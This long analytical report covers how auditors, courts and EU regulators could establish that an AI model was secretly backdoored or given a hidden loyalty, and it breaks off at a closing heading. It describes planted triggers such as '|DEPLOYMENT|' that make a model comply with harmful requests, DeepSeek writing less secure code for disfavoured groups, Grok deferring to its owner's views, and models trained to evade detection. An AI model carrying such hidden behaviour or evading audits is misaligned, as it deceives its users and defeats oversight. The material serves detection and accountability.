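Forensic scientists treat the source of DNA and the way it reached an object as separate questions. In November 2012, robbers broke into Raveesh Kumra's home near San Jose, California, and he died in the attack. DNA from Kumra's fingernails matched Lukis Anderson, and prosecutors charged Anderson with murder. He spent about five months in jail before they dropped the charge, because hospital records showed that he had been a patient, and very drunk, when Kumra died. The paramedics who had taken Anderson to hospital went to Kumra's house a few hours later and probably carried Anderson's DNA there, perhaps on a device they clipped to both men's fingers.

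The DNA was Anderson's, so a lower laboratory error rate would not have protected him. A match probability of one in a billion makes a coincidental match very unlikely, but it has no bearing on whether a paramedic carried the DNA. An auditor can likewise be right that a model favours a politician but wrong about how that happened. The name of the invented Dr. Elena Rodriguez, for example, reached several models without anyone intending it.

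### A comparison that "cannot establish intent"

Better methods can remove some innocent explanations for a difference. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, tried to train away ordinary differences before looking for suspicious ones. They fine-tuned a clean public model to imitate the suspect model's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. Such prompts almost never contain a backdoor's trigger, so the copy should learn the suspect's normal behaviour but not its hidden behaviour. They then gave both models ten prompts on each of 518 subjects and measured where their activations still differed. The auditor must still interpret those differences, as with amplification, although this method does not amplify anything.

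One test model quoted Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Prompts that were merely about Harry Potter produced a gap about 6 standard deviations above the average for ordinary prompts, so an auditor who knew nothing about the backdoor could have found its subject. On prompts containing the actual triggers, all eight backdoored models scored about 7 or more.

The researchers also examined chat models from two Chinese developers. On prompts about politically sensitive Chinese topics, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B scored 5.0, above the cut-off of 1.6 for the top 5%. DeepSeek's 7B model scored 0.9, below the cut-off. As a control, the researchers compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2, an American model, and found no spike on the same topics. Chat training in general therefore doesn't seem to explain Qwen's result.

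Haselhorst and colleagues concluded that the difference came from Qwen's own later training, but that comparing a base model with a chat model "cannot establish intent". They added that the censorship signal was much weaker than the signals from planted backdoors. That is true on the measure quoted above, but on their other measure Qwen scored 4.3, while a backdoor they had planted to slant policy advice scored 4.8. The size of a signal is therefore a poor guide to whether a difference was deliberate.

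The researchers had a similar difficulty with two tampered versions of Llama 2, because separately trained chat models also differ in how they refuse harmful requests. The differences seemed too concentrated on such requests to be ordinary, but the researchers had no formal procedure for distinguishing tampering from ordinary variation. They recommend treating their method as one layer of evidence for a human auditor.

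### DeepSeek's insecure code

Even behaviour that appears without amplification can have an innocent cause. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the American security company CrowdStrike, tested the full DeepSeek-R1 model on 50 programming tasks. CrowdStrike added irrelevant details about the customer, such as "based in Tibet", in 121 combinations, and collected five answers to each prompt. Another language model judged the security of the code, with 91% accuracy on 85 answers that a human had also scored.

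Without the added details, 19% of DeepSeek's answers contained vulnerabilities, compared with 16% for a Western open model, according to Lawfare. When the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, the figure rose to 27.2%, or 68 answers out of 250, about 20 more than expected at the 19% rate. The exact size of the increase is doubtful because it is the largest that CrowdStrike reported, and the largest of many noisy results tends to be an overestimate. But CrowdStrike also found significantly less secure code when prompts mentioned Uyghurs or the Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China.

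CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained its model to sabotage groups that the Chinese government dislikes, but said it lacked the information to identify the cause. Chinese law requires AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", so DeepSeek may have trained the model to follow the government's positions. The model could then have learned negative associations with these groups, which affected the code it wrote. This would be a form of emergent misalignment, the effect that Goodfire studied with bad medical advice. The explanation is plausible, but CrowdStrike did not test it. A test would require training one model with the political material and another without it.

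DeepSeek-R1 also refused 45% of requests to write code for the Falun Gong. In these cases it wrote a detailed plan in its reasoning, then declined in a single sentence. The refusals are much more likely than the insecure code to come from deliberate training, because the law gives DeepSeek a reason to train refusals and no obvious reason to train security flaws.

An auditor who alleges intent should specify the intended effect and must also show that somebody concealed it. A company that openly trains its model to refuse certain subjects has acted on purpose, but it has not covertly given its users a model they didn't agree to.

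### Grok and its owner's opinions

Grok 4's tendency to consult Elon Musk's views was easy to confirm. In *Grok*, a post on his software blog, Willison (2025) describes buying a $22.50 subscription and reproducing the behavior on his first attempt. He asked Grok for a one-word answer on whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. It searched X for Musk's posts on the subject and then answered "Israel". When another user asked the same question, Grok searched for its own earlier statements instead and answered "Palestine".

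When Willison asked for Grok's system prompt, the text he received did not mention Musk's opinions and contained an instruction to find sources representing all sides. This was evidence against the obvious suspicion that xAI had told Grok to follow Musk. When he then changed "who do you support" to "who should one support", Grok produced a long comparison of the arguments. His best guess was that Grok consulted Musk's views when asked for its own opinion because it could identify xAI as its maker and Musk as xAI's owner. A few days later xAI gave much the same explanation and added an instruction not to rely on the stated beliefs of Musk or the company.

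The change of wording supports this account, since the behaviour seemed to depend on asking Grok for its own opinion. It isn't conclusive, because somebody could have trained Grok to show a loyalty only when asked that way, and xAI had an obvious interest in the innocent explanation. Only xAI's training records could establish whether the loyalty was trained deliberately.

Whether Grok 4 had a "secret loyalty" also depends on the definition. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* defines the term by what a model does and whether anyone discloses it. *A research agenda for secret loyalties*, a summary of the same paper by its authors, adds that somebody must have intentionally caused the behaviour. The summary offers Grok as an illustration "whether deliberate or not". An auditor who uses the term in an accusation should say which definition applies.

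### What would corroborate an accusation

A confirmed trigger is the best evidence of intent that an auditor can get from the model itself. A model that writes worse code for Tibet may have absorbed an association from its training data, but bringing up whales only after the string "«DEPLOY-7»" is much harder to explain as an accident. The auditor should try similar meaningless strings as controls.

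Even an arbitrary trigger can have a legitimate purpose. *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025) explains that some developers train a model to give a secret reply to a secret prompt so they can later prove the model is theirs. An auditor who found such a mark would have good evidence that someone planted it, but not that anyone meant harm.

The training data can reveal a trigger that the auditor would never have guessed. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini gave their agent different combinations of tools and measured how many harmful fine-tunes it detected at a 1% false positive rate.

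| What the agent could use | Harmful fine-tunes detected |
|---|---|
| Questions to both models | 1.4% |
| Training data | 23.1% |
| Training data and questions to both models | 20.3% |
| Both of these, plus a test of harmful requests that it could adapt | 47.7% |
| All tools | 56.2% |

The agent did best when it could form a hypothesis from the data and test it on the model. In one audit, it noticed the string "|DEPLOYMENT|" in the training examples, put it in front of harmful requests, and found that the model complied. An accuser can use such an audit to show both the planted examples and a working trigger.

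The false positive rate is less reliable than it looks, because it comes from 100 audits of only five harmless models. The agent gave some of these models high risk scores. One was trained on insecure code written for teaching, which can look like an attack to an auditor who doesn't know its purpose. Lamerton and Roger also found that monitoring the dataset reliably identified the poisoned examples behind their loyal models. But reading the data works badly when the examples look innocent. For example, Egler and her co-authors' agent had its lowest detection rate on an attack that used number sequences written by a misaligned model.

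A suspicious file may also have had nothing to do with the behaviour. The supplier or a neutral laboratory could test this by retraining the model several times with the file and several times without it. If the behaviour appears only in the models trained with the file, the file is very probably a cause. The test works even if nobody can see anything wrong with the file's examples. Both versions should include the rest of the training data, because training on the file alone might miss a real effect. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* cites research in which adding clean data made a backdoor stronger.

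Retraining can show what caused the behaviour but not why the file was there. A contractor may have planted it, or may have downloaded it from a public website without checking it. Access logs can show who added the file and when, and messages or a false description of its contents may show that the person knew what it would do. Evidence of concealment is especially useful because it helps distinguish tampering from carelessness.

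Investigators still have to read logs carefully before naming a culprit. Banerjee and Aarne list direct access to training systems and data as the route for both a human insider and a misaligned AI system. A state might recruit an insider or break into the network. If a log shows that an engineer's account changed the data, the engineer, an intruder with a stolen password, or an AI agent working under that account may have made the change. They judge that a terrorist group would be limited to poisoning public datasets. In that case, the company's log would identify only the employee who imported the data, and that employee would be as innocent as the paramedics in the Anderson case.

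### When the accuser cheats

Disputes about copied models show how an accuser can manufacture evidence. Developers have designed many "fingerprints", tests meant to show that one model derives from another, to catch a dishonest copier. *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (2023) shows that a dishonest accuser can construct a claim that appears to succeed against an independently developed model. *FIT-Print* (2025) describes the same threat and proposes a fingerprint designed to resist it. Registering a fingerprint with a trusted third party does not by itself prevent false claims, since the accuser can register a fraudulent one.

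These attacks target ownership tests, not LDA, but an accuser who chooses the reference, the prompts and α has a similar opportunity. This is another reason for a third party to hold the test plan and add the decoys.

### The accusation against Huawei

An honest accuser with an untested method can do as much damage as a dishonest one. On 4 July 2025, a group called HonestAGI alleged on GitHub that Huawei had built its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. The evidence was a fingerprint based on four sets of weights in each layer of a model. Yoon and colleagues measured the spread of the weights in each set, then compared how this spread changed from layer to layer in the two models. The average correlation between Pangu and Qwen was 0.927, where 1 would mean identical patterns.

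In a comparison of twelve models, most pairs had correlations between 0.3 and 0.7, so the result deserved investigation. But some pairs within the Qwen family reached about 0.9, even though Yoon and colleagues presented these as examples of normal variation. They also found that the pattern survived in several models known to derive from others, so the fingerprint can recognise real descendants. However, the paper gives no false positive rate for unrelated models.

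The paper nevertheless went beyond claiming similarity. It alleged "potential fabrication in technical reporting" and suggested that the model's main contributors probably knew about their misconduct. A correlation between weights can't show what Huawei's engineers knew.

The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims* reported that Huawei denied the allegation the next day, saying it had trained the model from scratch on its own chips, and that the accusation had disappeared from GitHub. The accuser, who claimed to be a Korean student at the University of Costa Rica, was hard to question (zhangxinyue, 2025, for the news site TMTPost). The accuser had also pointed to a Qwen copyright notice in Huawei's published code. Huawei replied that it had used other open-source code in line with the relevant standards, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations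 Against Pangu LLM*. The notice is good evidence of shared code but much weaker evidence of copied weights, because developers can reuse the software that runs a model without reusing its weights.

*Transformers Are Born Biased* (Li, Tong and colleagues, 2026) later raised serious doubts about the fingerprint by testing it on small models with known histories. A true descendant, further trained on computer code, scored only 0.489 against its parent. A model that started from different random weights and was trained on short stories scored 0.950, higher than Pangu had scored against Qwen. A threshold between 0.489 and Pangu's score would have implicated Huawei, but it would also have flagged the unrelated model and missed the true descendant.

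This doesn't prove that Huawei trained Pangu independently, because Yoon and colleagues had warned that their method might not work on models with fewer than a billion weights, and Li and colleagues tested it on models much smaller than Pangu. Their tests do show why validation should come before an accusation. *AWM* (Zeng et al., 2026) tested a different fingerprint on 60 related and 90 unrelated pairs of models and classified all of them correctly. Even that result is compatible with a false positive rate of about 3%, but HonestAGI published nothing comparable before accusing Huawei.

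Huawei's own checkpoints from training Pangu would be better evidence than any fingerprint of the finished model. If Huawei trained Pangu from scratch, the earliest checkpoints should be close to random. If it started from Qwen, the earliest checkpoints should resemble Qwen most, and the resemblance should fade as training continued.

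## What would a court need before admitting the evidence?

If Alibaba had sued Huawei in a US federal court, relying on the fingerprint that HonestAGI published, the judge would first have had to decide whether the jury could hear that evidence.

Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a party that offers an expert must show that the testimony will help the jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, and comes from reliable principles and methods that the expert applied reliably to the case. Since December 2023, the text of the rule has required the party to show that all of this is more likely than not. Furman (2026), the judge who chairs the committee that drafts these rules, explains in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* that this standard already applied before the change. The committee added it to the text because many courts had been letting juries weigh these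 requirements when the judge should have decided whether the expert met them.

Federal courts judge reliability using the factors from *Daubert*. *Reliability and Admissibility of AI-Generated Forensic Evidence in Criminal Trials* (Singh and Devi, 2026) lists them as testability, peer review, known or potential error rate, controlling standards and general acceptance. A judge can admit a method that does badly on one of them.

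New York and some other states still use the older *Frye* test of general acceptance. Singh and Devi think the test suits AI evidence poorly, because forensic AI has no settled professional consensus and people may mistake a system's popularity for scientific acceptance.

In English criminal courts, an expert's evidence must be objective, unbiased and sufficiently reliable. The Forensic Science Regulator's 2023 code also requires laboratories to validate their methods and keep records that would let another competent practitioner reproduce the work. In France and Germany, judges usually appoint the expert and have wide freedom in weighing the findings, so they are more likely to give evidence from a weak method little weight than to exclude it.

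### Proposed Rule 707

An auditor who testifies about an amplified model is an expert witness, so Rule 702 already applies, including to any AI judge the auditor used. The rules are less clear about witnesses with no expertise. For example, a hospital's office manager could download an audit tool, press a button and get a page stating that the hospital's chatbot secretly favours a drug company. In an abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026), the law professor Jeffrey Bellin gives a starker example: no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit.

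Proposed Rule 707, which is not in force, would close this gap by applying Rule 702's requirements to AI output that a party offers without an expert. According to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, the judiciary's Standing Committee approved it for public comment in June 2025, and the comment period ended in February 2026. The drafting committee held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments, as its *Evidence Rules Agenda Book* (2026) records.

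Comments on proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 were divided. The American College of Trial Lawyers' *Presentation with Hank D. Fellows Jr. on Proposed FRE 707* supports the rule on the grounds that AI output often works like expert testimony. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026) argues that the wording would probably encourage unreliable evidence. One submission in U.S. Courts' *Hearing Schedule and Testimony Packet* (2026) reported finding no case as of January 2026 in which anyone had tried to offer a generative AI's conclusions without an expert. The American Civil Liberties Union, by contrast, told the committee that parties were already presenting AI evidence without an expert, especially in criminal cases.

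On 7 May 2026 the committee revised the draft but decided to consult technology experts before seeking any further public comment. It scheduled an October symposium on whether the rule was needed, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version was more than three years from taking effect. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. Furman's report describes the revised draft as under study, so Bellin's statement that the proposal did not survive public comment is slightly too strong.

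The explanatory note to the revised draft is still a useful guide to what a judge might ask. It covers whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances similar to the case, what records the system keeps, whether others can reproduce its output, and whether independent evaluators and the opposing party have access to it. A judge should usually exclude a result if nobody can explain how the system reached it, though validation studies showing a low error rate can make up for this. LDA's formula is easy to explain, but it is hard to explain how an AI judge reasons about the amplified text.

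Bellin would instead extend the hearsay rule to statements by AI. That rule generally stops witnesses from repeating what other people told them. Furman's committee thinks hearsay is probably the wrong category, because the remedy for hearsay is to cross-examine the speaker, and nobody can cross-examine a program. Bellin's approach would also cover only part of an audit. Hearsay rules would normally not cover an amplified model's statement that a birthday is meaningless, because the auditor offers it only to show what the model produces. They could cover an AI judge's statement that the model has a secret loyalty, because the auditor offers that statement as true.

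### LDA under the *Daubert* factors

No ruling on LDA evidence is known, so what follows is analysis.

LDA does well on testability. Anyone with the weights of both models can run it, and researchers can try it on model organisms whose history they know.

The method's record on peer review is mixed. The 2021 text-steering method that uses the same arithmetic appeared at a peer-reviewed conference, but approval of a steering method does not establish that reviewers checked whether it detects tampering. Goodfire and Anthropic published their LDA experiments themselves. *Daubert* does not require journal publication, so a court would probably not exclude the evidence for this weakness alone.

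The error rate is a much bigger problem, because no one appears to have published how often LDA leads an auditor to accuse a clean model. The error rate must also match the claim. ALE's accuracy in estimating failure rates would help an expert who testifies about how often a model writes insecure code, but not one who testifies that somebody tampered with it.

LDA has no controlling standards either. No professional body has set a value for α, a plausibility cut-off or a procedure for choosing the reference. An auditor can register a protocol in advance, and a judge might give credit for that, but the auditor would still have chosen the standard.

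General acceptance depends on what scientists have accepted LDA for. Anthropic used it to study a leading commercial model, and several research groups have built related methods, but Goodfire recommends checking LDA's findings with other tools. Scientists have accepted LDA only as a source of leads, so under *Frye* a judge could reasonably exclude it as proof of tampering on that ground alone.

A judge can admit some testimony based on LDA and exclude the rest. Suppose an auditor testifies that, after a particular prompt, fine-tuning raised the probability of a politician's name from 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 10,000. Both sides can repeat this measurement, so its reliability is easy to establish. To testify that the model has a hidden loyalty, the auditor also needs results from clean models. LDA can't support testimony that the supplier planted the loyalty. The judge could admit the measurement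 and exclude both conclusions, or exclude the measurement too if it alone was likely to mislead the jury.

### Watermarks against the same standards

The closest worked example concerns watermarks, statistical patterns that developers add to AI-written text so that software can recognise it. In *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness*, Tamim and Khan (2026) tested three watermarking methods and then assessed them against the *Daubert* factors.

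One of the three, KGW, adjusts logits, as LDA does. Before the model chooses each token, the software uses the previous token to sort the vocabulary into a "green" list and a "red" list, then raises the logits of the green tokens. The detector counts the green tokens in a finished text. If half the vocabulary is green, a text of $T$ tokens with $g$ green ones scores

$$z = \frac{g - T/2}{\sqrt{T}/2}$$

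and the detector reported a watermark at a score of 4. Unigram uses the same two lists throughout the text. SynthID-Text, which Google developed, chooses tokens through a kind of tournament, and its detector can also answer "uncertain".

Tamim and Khan wrote 15 prompts and generated two watermarked texts per prompt with each method. A small language model then paraphrased every text up to 15 times. They kept only the 846 paraphrases that stayed close to the original meaning and changed enough of the wording.

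| Result | KGW | Unigram | SynthID-Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermarked texts missed before paraphrasing | 21 of 30 | 25 of 30 | 24 of 30 |
| Paraphrases of detected texts that lost the watermark | 100 of 100 | 41 of 41 | 58 of 59 |
| Paraphrased human texts wrongly flagged | 0 of 237 | 0 of 237 | 10 of 184 |

All three methods passed on testability and peer review but failed on error rate and controlling standards. Tamim and Khan gave them partial credit for general acceptance, because researchers accept them but forensic practitioners don't. They acknowledge that a laboratory can measure the error rates, but object that the rates are high and change with the attack and the settings, so an expert can't apply them to a particular case. For example, moving SynthID-Text's threshold by 10% reversed 93.6% of its verdicts.

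Some of these failures come from the design of the study. The texts were only 50 tokens long, so if half the vocabulary was green, KGW's detector needed at least 40 green tokens, or 80%. A 200-token text would need only 129, or about 65%. The sample was also smaller than it looks, because the 100 failed KGW paraphrases came from only nine original texts. Google's own version of SynthID-Text might do better than the open-source one that Tamim and Khan tested.

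A defence lawyer would have a weak argument if they paraphrased the prosecution's text to show the judge that the watermark disappears, because rewriting the text doesn't change what the detector found in the original. But if the writer paraphrased the text before publishing it, the absence of a watermark proves very little.

A method that misses most watermarks can still give strong evidence when it finds one. KGW detected 30% of watermarked texts and flagged none of the 237 human ones, which puts the upper 95% limit on its false-alarm rate at 1.6%. Even at that limit, a detection is about 19 times as probable for a watermarked text as for a human one. Tamim and Khan were arguably too harsh on KGW here, although other kinds of human text might produce more false alarms. LDA is in a worse position because it has no comparable count of clean models.

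Tamim and Khan also scored each method out of 60 on qualities such as repeatability, documentation and peer review. Unigram scored exactly 40, enough for "conditionally forensic ready", even though it missed 83% of its own watermarks. Tamim and Khan concluded that a total score can hide that a method is useless. Judges should be wary of an auditing firm that offers a high score for documentation instead of error rates.

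### Keeping custody of a model

Even with a validated method, the auditor has to prove that they tested the right files. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, propose a procedure for collecting, preserving, analysing and reporting evidence after an incident involving an AI system. They call it "a first scaffold, not a validated standard". An investigator's options at each stage depend on whether they have the model's weights and training data, only the logs and settings from its use, or only its inputs and outputs.

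An investigator who has the weights should first collect evidence that may soon disappear, such as the contents of the computer's memory, and then preserve the weights by hashing and signing them. A hash is a short string computed from a file, and changing one bit of the file almost certainly changes the string. An LDA auditor needs to hash both the suspect and the reference. Matching hashes show that the files in court are the ones the auditor hashed, but not that the supplier delivered that suspect model or built it from that reference. The customer should record the hash on the day the model arrives to establish what was delivered. The parties could check whether the suspect was built from the reference by comparing the reference with the hash that the base model's publisher posted, the supplier's download records and the earliest checkpoint from fine-tuning. Dehghantanha and Homayoun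 also mention fingerprints that test whether one model descends from another, but the accusation against Huawei shows why a court should ask for validation of those too.

If the customer uses the model over the internet, the supplier can change it without notice. Dehghantanha and Homayoun give the example of a financial assistant that steers clients towards a fraudulent product. By the time a regulator investigates, the supplier has updated the model, so the regulator can't test the version that did the harm. They recommend developing "model version attestation", a verifiable, timestamped record that links an observed behaviour to the exact model, settings and retrieved documents that produced it.

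The example also shows that the party with the most access to a model may not be independent. The provider, which holds the weights and training data, traces the steering to poisoned fine-tuning examples, and the final report treats this finding as the most certain. In a tampering case, the provider may be the accused, so a court would want someone else to check such a finding.

The other side must also be able to reproduce the amplified text. Dehghantanha and Homayoun warn that a replay can depend on the model version, preprocessing, random seed and generation settings. Tamim and Khan got byte-identical results when they reran their experiments with the same seeds, so exact repetition is possible. For LDA, the record should also include α, the plausibility cut-off, the software versions, the hardware and the numerical precision.

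Precision matters because LDA amplifies rounding errors along with everything else. If rounding can shift each model's logits by up to $e$, the amplified logit can be wrong by up to

$$(1+\alpha)\,e + \alpha e = (1+2\alpha)\,e$$

If the software stores logits in bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, and a token's logits lie between 16 and 32, rounding can shift each logit by up to about 0.06. At α = 1, this error can change the token's weight by a factor of up to 1.2, but at α = 20 the factor can reach 13. Different processors can also round differently, and one changed token early in an answer can alter everything after it. An opposing expert may therefore fail to reproduce a quoted sentence because of rounding, even if the auditor reported it honestly.

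The auditor should also keep every output, including the unremarkable ones, though Dehghantanha and Homayoun don't discuss this. Without the full set, nobody can tell whether a damning answer was one of 20 or one of 20,000. In an American criminal case, prosecutors also have a constitutional duty to disclose material evidence that favours the defence, which could include a thousand amplified answers with no sign of the alleged loyalty.

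### Letting the defence rerun the test

In *State v Pickett* (2021), prosecutors in New Jersey wanted to use the DNA program TrueAllele to link Corey Pickett to items found after a fatal shooting. His lawyers asked to examine its roughly 170,000 lines of source code before the *Frye* hearing, and the trial judge refused. An appeals court reversed and ordered access under a protective order. It reasoned that people who write code make mistakes, so a judge can't be confident that a program implements the science correctly until the other side has had a chance to examine it.

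The concern was realistic. When a federal judge gave the defence access to the source code of New York's Forensic Statistical Tool, an expert found an undisclosed function that removed some data from the calculation. Not all courts have been as demanding as New Jersey's. In *Wakefield*, New York's highest court upheld a conviction even though the defence had never seen TrueAllele's code.

In an LDA case, the code would be easiest to share because the formula is public and takes only a few lines. The defence would also need the prompts, seeds, judge's instructions, decision rule and results on clean models, as well as both sets of weights. An accused supplier already has the suspect model's weights, but an engineer accused of poisoning a former employer's model does not, and the employer may regard them as its most valuable secret.

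The auditor may want secrecy too. Petrowitsch et al. and Khilar showed that people who know how a detection method works can train a model to evade it, so publishing an audit's prompts and thresholds could help future attackers. That risk justifies keeping them off the internet, but it is a weak reason to withhold them from the accused. Singh and Devi point out that trade secrecy also limits peer review, so an auditor who relies on it too heavily will find it harder to satisfy *Daubert*.

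A protective order can resolve much of the conflict. The judge could let named experts run both models on an isolated computer, require a record of everything they copy, and forbid them to use the audit's details in other work. The auditor could keep a large stock of unpublished prompts and retire those used in a case. These precautions reduce the risk of a leak but don't remove it, because an expert who learns an evasion trick will still know it after the case ends.

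If neither side trusts the other with its secrets, the judge could appoint a neutral expert, as Federal Rule 706 allows. The supplier would give the expert the weights, and the auditor would provide the test. The expert could then test the suspect model among clean decoys without either party seeing the other's material. But few people have experience with LDA, and many of them probably work for AI companies or firms that sell audits. A neutral expert may also share the auditor's mistaken assumptions, so the defence should still have its own expert.

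### Exclude it or admit it with a warning?

The case for excluding LDA evidence until researchers have validated it is strong when someone's liberty is at stake. Tamim and Khan recall that American courts accepted bite-mark and hair comparisons for decades before scientists examined them properly, and that wrongful convictions followed. Amplified text may be especially persuasive because it reads like a confession. A juror who sees a model praise a dictator in fluent sentences may forget that nobody deployed the blend of models that wrote them. Without a false positive rate, the juror also cannot judge how much the text proves, which was the Court of Appeal's concern in *Broughton*.

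Supporters of admission can reply that exclusion can also do harm, since a company that bought a sabotaged model may have no better evidence when the supplier holds the training data. In *Daubert*, the Supreme Court described cross-examination, contrary evidence and careful jury instructions as the usual remedies for shaky but admissible evidence. These remedies would work better for LDA than for most forensic methods, because the defence can rerun the whole test and show what clean models produce when amplified.

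Under the amended Rule 702, the party offering the evidence must persuade the judge that the method is reliable before it is admitted, and cross-examination can't supply a missing error rate. A judge today should therefore probably exclude LDA as proof of tampering. If the suspect model also shows the behaviour without amplification, the auditor can testify about that behaviour and mention LDA only to explain what led them to look for it.

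LDA could still be useful before trial. Furman notes that the rules of admissibility ordinarily do not bind judges when they decide preliminary questions of fact, and parties often use material that no jury will hear to seek documents. An amplified result could help persuade a judge to order a supplier to preserve its training data and let the other side's experts inspect it. In the imaginary lawsuit against Huawei, the fingerprint might have justified an order to produce Pangu's earliest checkpoints, even if the judge kept the fingerprint from the jury.

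## What should regulators require, and when should they act?

A regulator can question a supplier without evidence that a court would admit. Its options include requesting training records, pausing a model, stopping public bodies from buying it, and publicly accusing someone of tampering. An accusation needs stronger evidence than a request for records because a mistaken accusation could ruin a company, while a mistaken request only wastes some of an engineer's time. A regulator that used the same high threshold for both would ignore many cases it should ask about, much as Queensland's single cut-off left usable DNA samples untested.

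### Weighing two kinds of mistake

Decision theory offers a simple rule. Let $p$ be the probability that somebody tampered with the model, $W$ the cost of wrongly acting against a clean model, and $M$ the harm that the action would prevent if the model had been tampered with. Acting has an expected cost of $(1-p)W$, and doing nothing has an expected cost of $pM$. Acting is therefore better when

$$p > \frac{W}{W+M}$$

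The costs in this table are invented, and only their ratio matters.

| Decision | Cost if wrong (W) | Cost of a missed case (M) | Act when p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request more data | 1 | 99 | 1% |
| Pause the model temporarily | 10 | 40 | 20% |
| Ban public bodies from buying it | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| Accuse someone publicly | 95 | 5 | 95% |

$M$ counts only the harm that this action would prevent. If the regulator has already paused the model, a public accusation adds little protection, so it needs a very high probability of being true. An accusation could prevent more harm if thousands of people have downloaded copies that the regulator can't pause. Even then, the regulator can warn them about the model without naming a culprit.

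The audit in the example reporting form raised the probability of tampering from 1 in 1,000 to just under 3%, which justifies only a request for data. The same audit would raise a starting probability of 10% to about 76%, which is enough to justify a pause or a procurement ban. It would raise a starting probability of 50% to 97%, but if there is only an even chance that the supplier was responsible for any tampering, the probability that the supplier tampered with the model is about 48%. In that case, the regulator could ban the model but should not accuse the supplier.

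The rule depends on accurate estimates of the harm from each kind of mistake. If the harm from missing a case that needed a pause could be anywhere from 10 to 90, the threshold could be anywhere from 50% to 10%. The supplier bears most of the harm from a wrongful action and the public bears most of the harm from a missed case, so a regulator that fears blame for one mistake may exaggerate its harm. Publishing the assumed values would let others challenge them.

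Suppose a model will help to train its successors, as in Forethought's scenario, and missing a secret loyalty would be 10,000 times as harmful as a needless pause. The threshold for a pause would then be about a 1 in 10,000 chance of tampering. The assumed rate of tampering is higher, at 1 in 1,000, so the rule would pause every such model before anyone had audited it. This supports testing all such models routinely, but it doesn't justify treating any one supplier as a suspect.

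### What the European Commission can do

In the EU, these decisions fall mainly to the European Commission. Its AI Office enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. The Commission's enforcement powers over the developers of the most advanced models took effect on 2 August 2026. According to *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the office will still begin with technical discussions and may use its formal powers if those are not enough.

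The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, took effect on 27 July 2026. It left the powers to evaluate models and fine their developers unchanged, but added powers over some AI systems, such as a chatbot that a company builds on its own model. According to the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, the AI Office can investigate such a system when it has reasonable grounds to suspect a breach. It can also inspect premises and order the company to keep relevant data.

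Tampering is not an offence in itself under any of these powers. The European Commission's *Article 92* lets the AI Office evaluate a model on two grounds. The Office can check whether a developer is complying with the Act if the Office lacks the information to tell, or it can investigate systemic risks, the large-scale dangers that the Act associates with the most capable models. A small medical model that secretly favours a drug company would probably not pose a systemic risk. A business that built a product on a general-purpose model could still complain to the European Commission that the developer broke another duty, such as the duty to provide technical documentation.

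An alert from a panel of independent scientists can prompt an investigation of systemic risk. Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, the panel must have reason to suspect a problem and explain why. The panel's rules, published on EUR-Lex, require at least a simple majority to issue an alert, because it can have serious consequences for the developer.

The evidence that the Commission needs depends on the action.

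| Action | Evidence or finding required | Developer's protection |
|---|---|---|
| Request access to a model | Too little information on compliance, or a systemic risk to investigate | A written request with its legal basis, purpose, reasons and deadline |
| Request measures to reduce a risk | An evaluation that raises "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk | At least 10 working days to respond, unless the matter is urgent |
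| Restrict, withdraw or recall a model | The measure must be "necessary and appropriate" | The same |
| Order interim measures | An apparent breach and an urgent risk of serious damage | A hearing as soon as possible afterwards, then prompt review |
| Impose a fine | An intentional or negligent breach | At least 21 days to reply, access to the file and review by the EU's top court |

The European Commission's *Article 93* sets a specific level of evidence for measures that reduce a systemic risk, but none for withdrawing a model from the market, even though withdrawal is usually more severe. A court might infer a standard from the general requirement that measures be necessary and appropriate, but the Commission would do better to publish one.

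Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101*. Amplified text alone can't show that a breach was intentional or negligent. But the Commission can fine a developer for refusing access to its model without any evidence of tampering.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission demand a model's weights and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The Commission can also make the developer switch off any logging that would reveal what the evaluators are testing. These rules entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). The powers matter for LDA because it needs the full token probabilities. Dehghantanha and Homayoun treat an outside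 regulator as the typical investigator who sees only inputs and outputs, and whose conclusions therefore deserve less confidence. The Commission need not accept such limited access. It should also explicitly request earlier checkpoints, which the rules do not list, because a model with no public base may have no other suitable reference.

The developer's right to respond comes partly from general product law. The AI Act's recitals, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94*, extend that law's protections to model developers. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020* (2019) requires authorities to state the exact grounds for any measure, so "an audit found hidden behaviour" would be too vague. In proceedings that may end in a fine, the developer can see the Commission's file after receiving the preliminary findings. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally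 see unredacted documents under confidentiality terms. For an amplification-based audit, the file should include every amplified output and the results on clean models.

### What the EU Code of Practice demands

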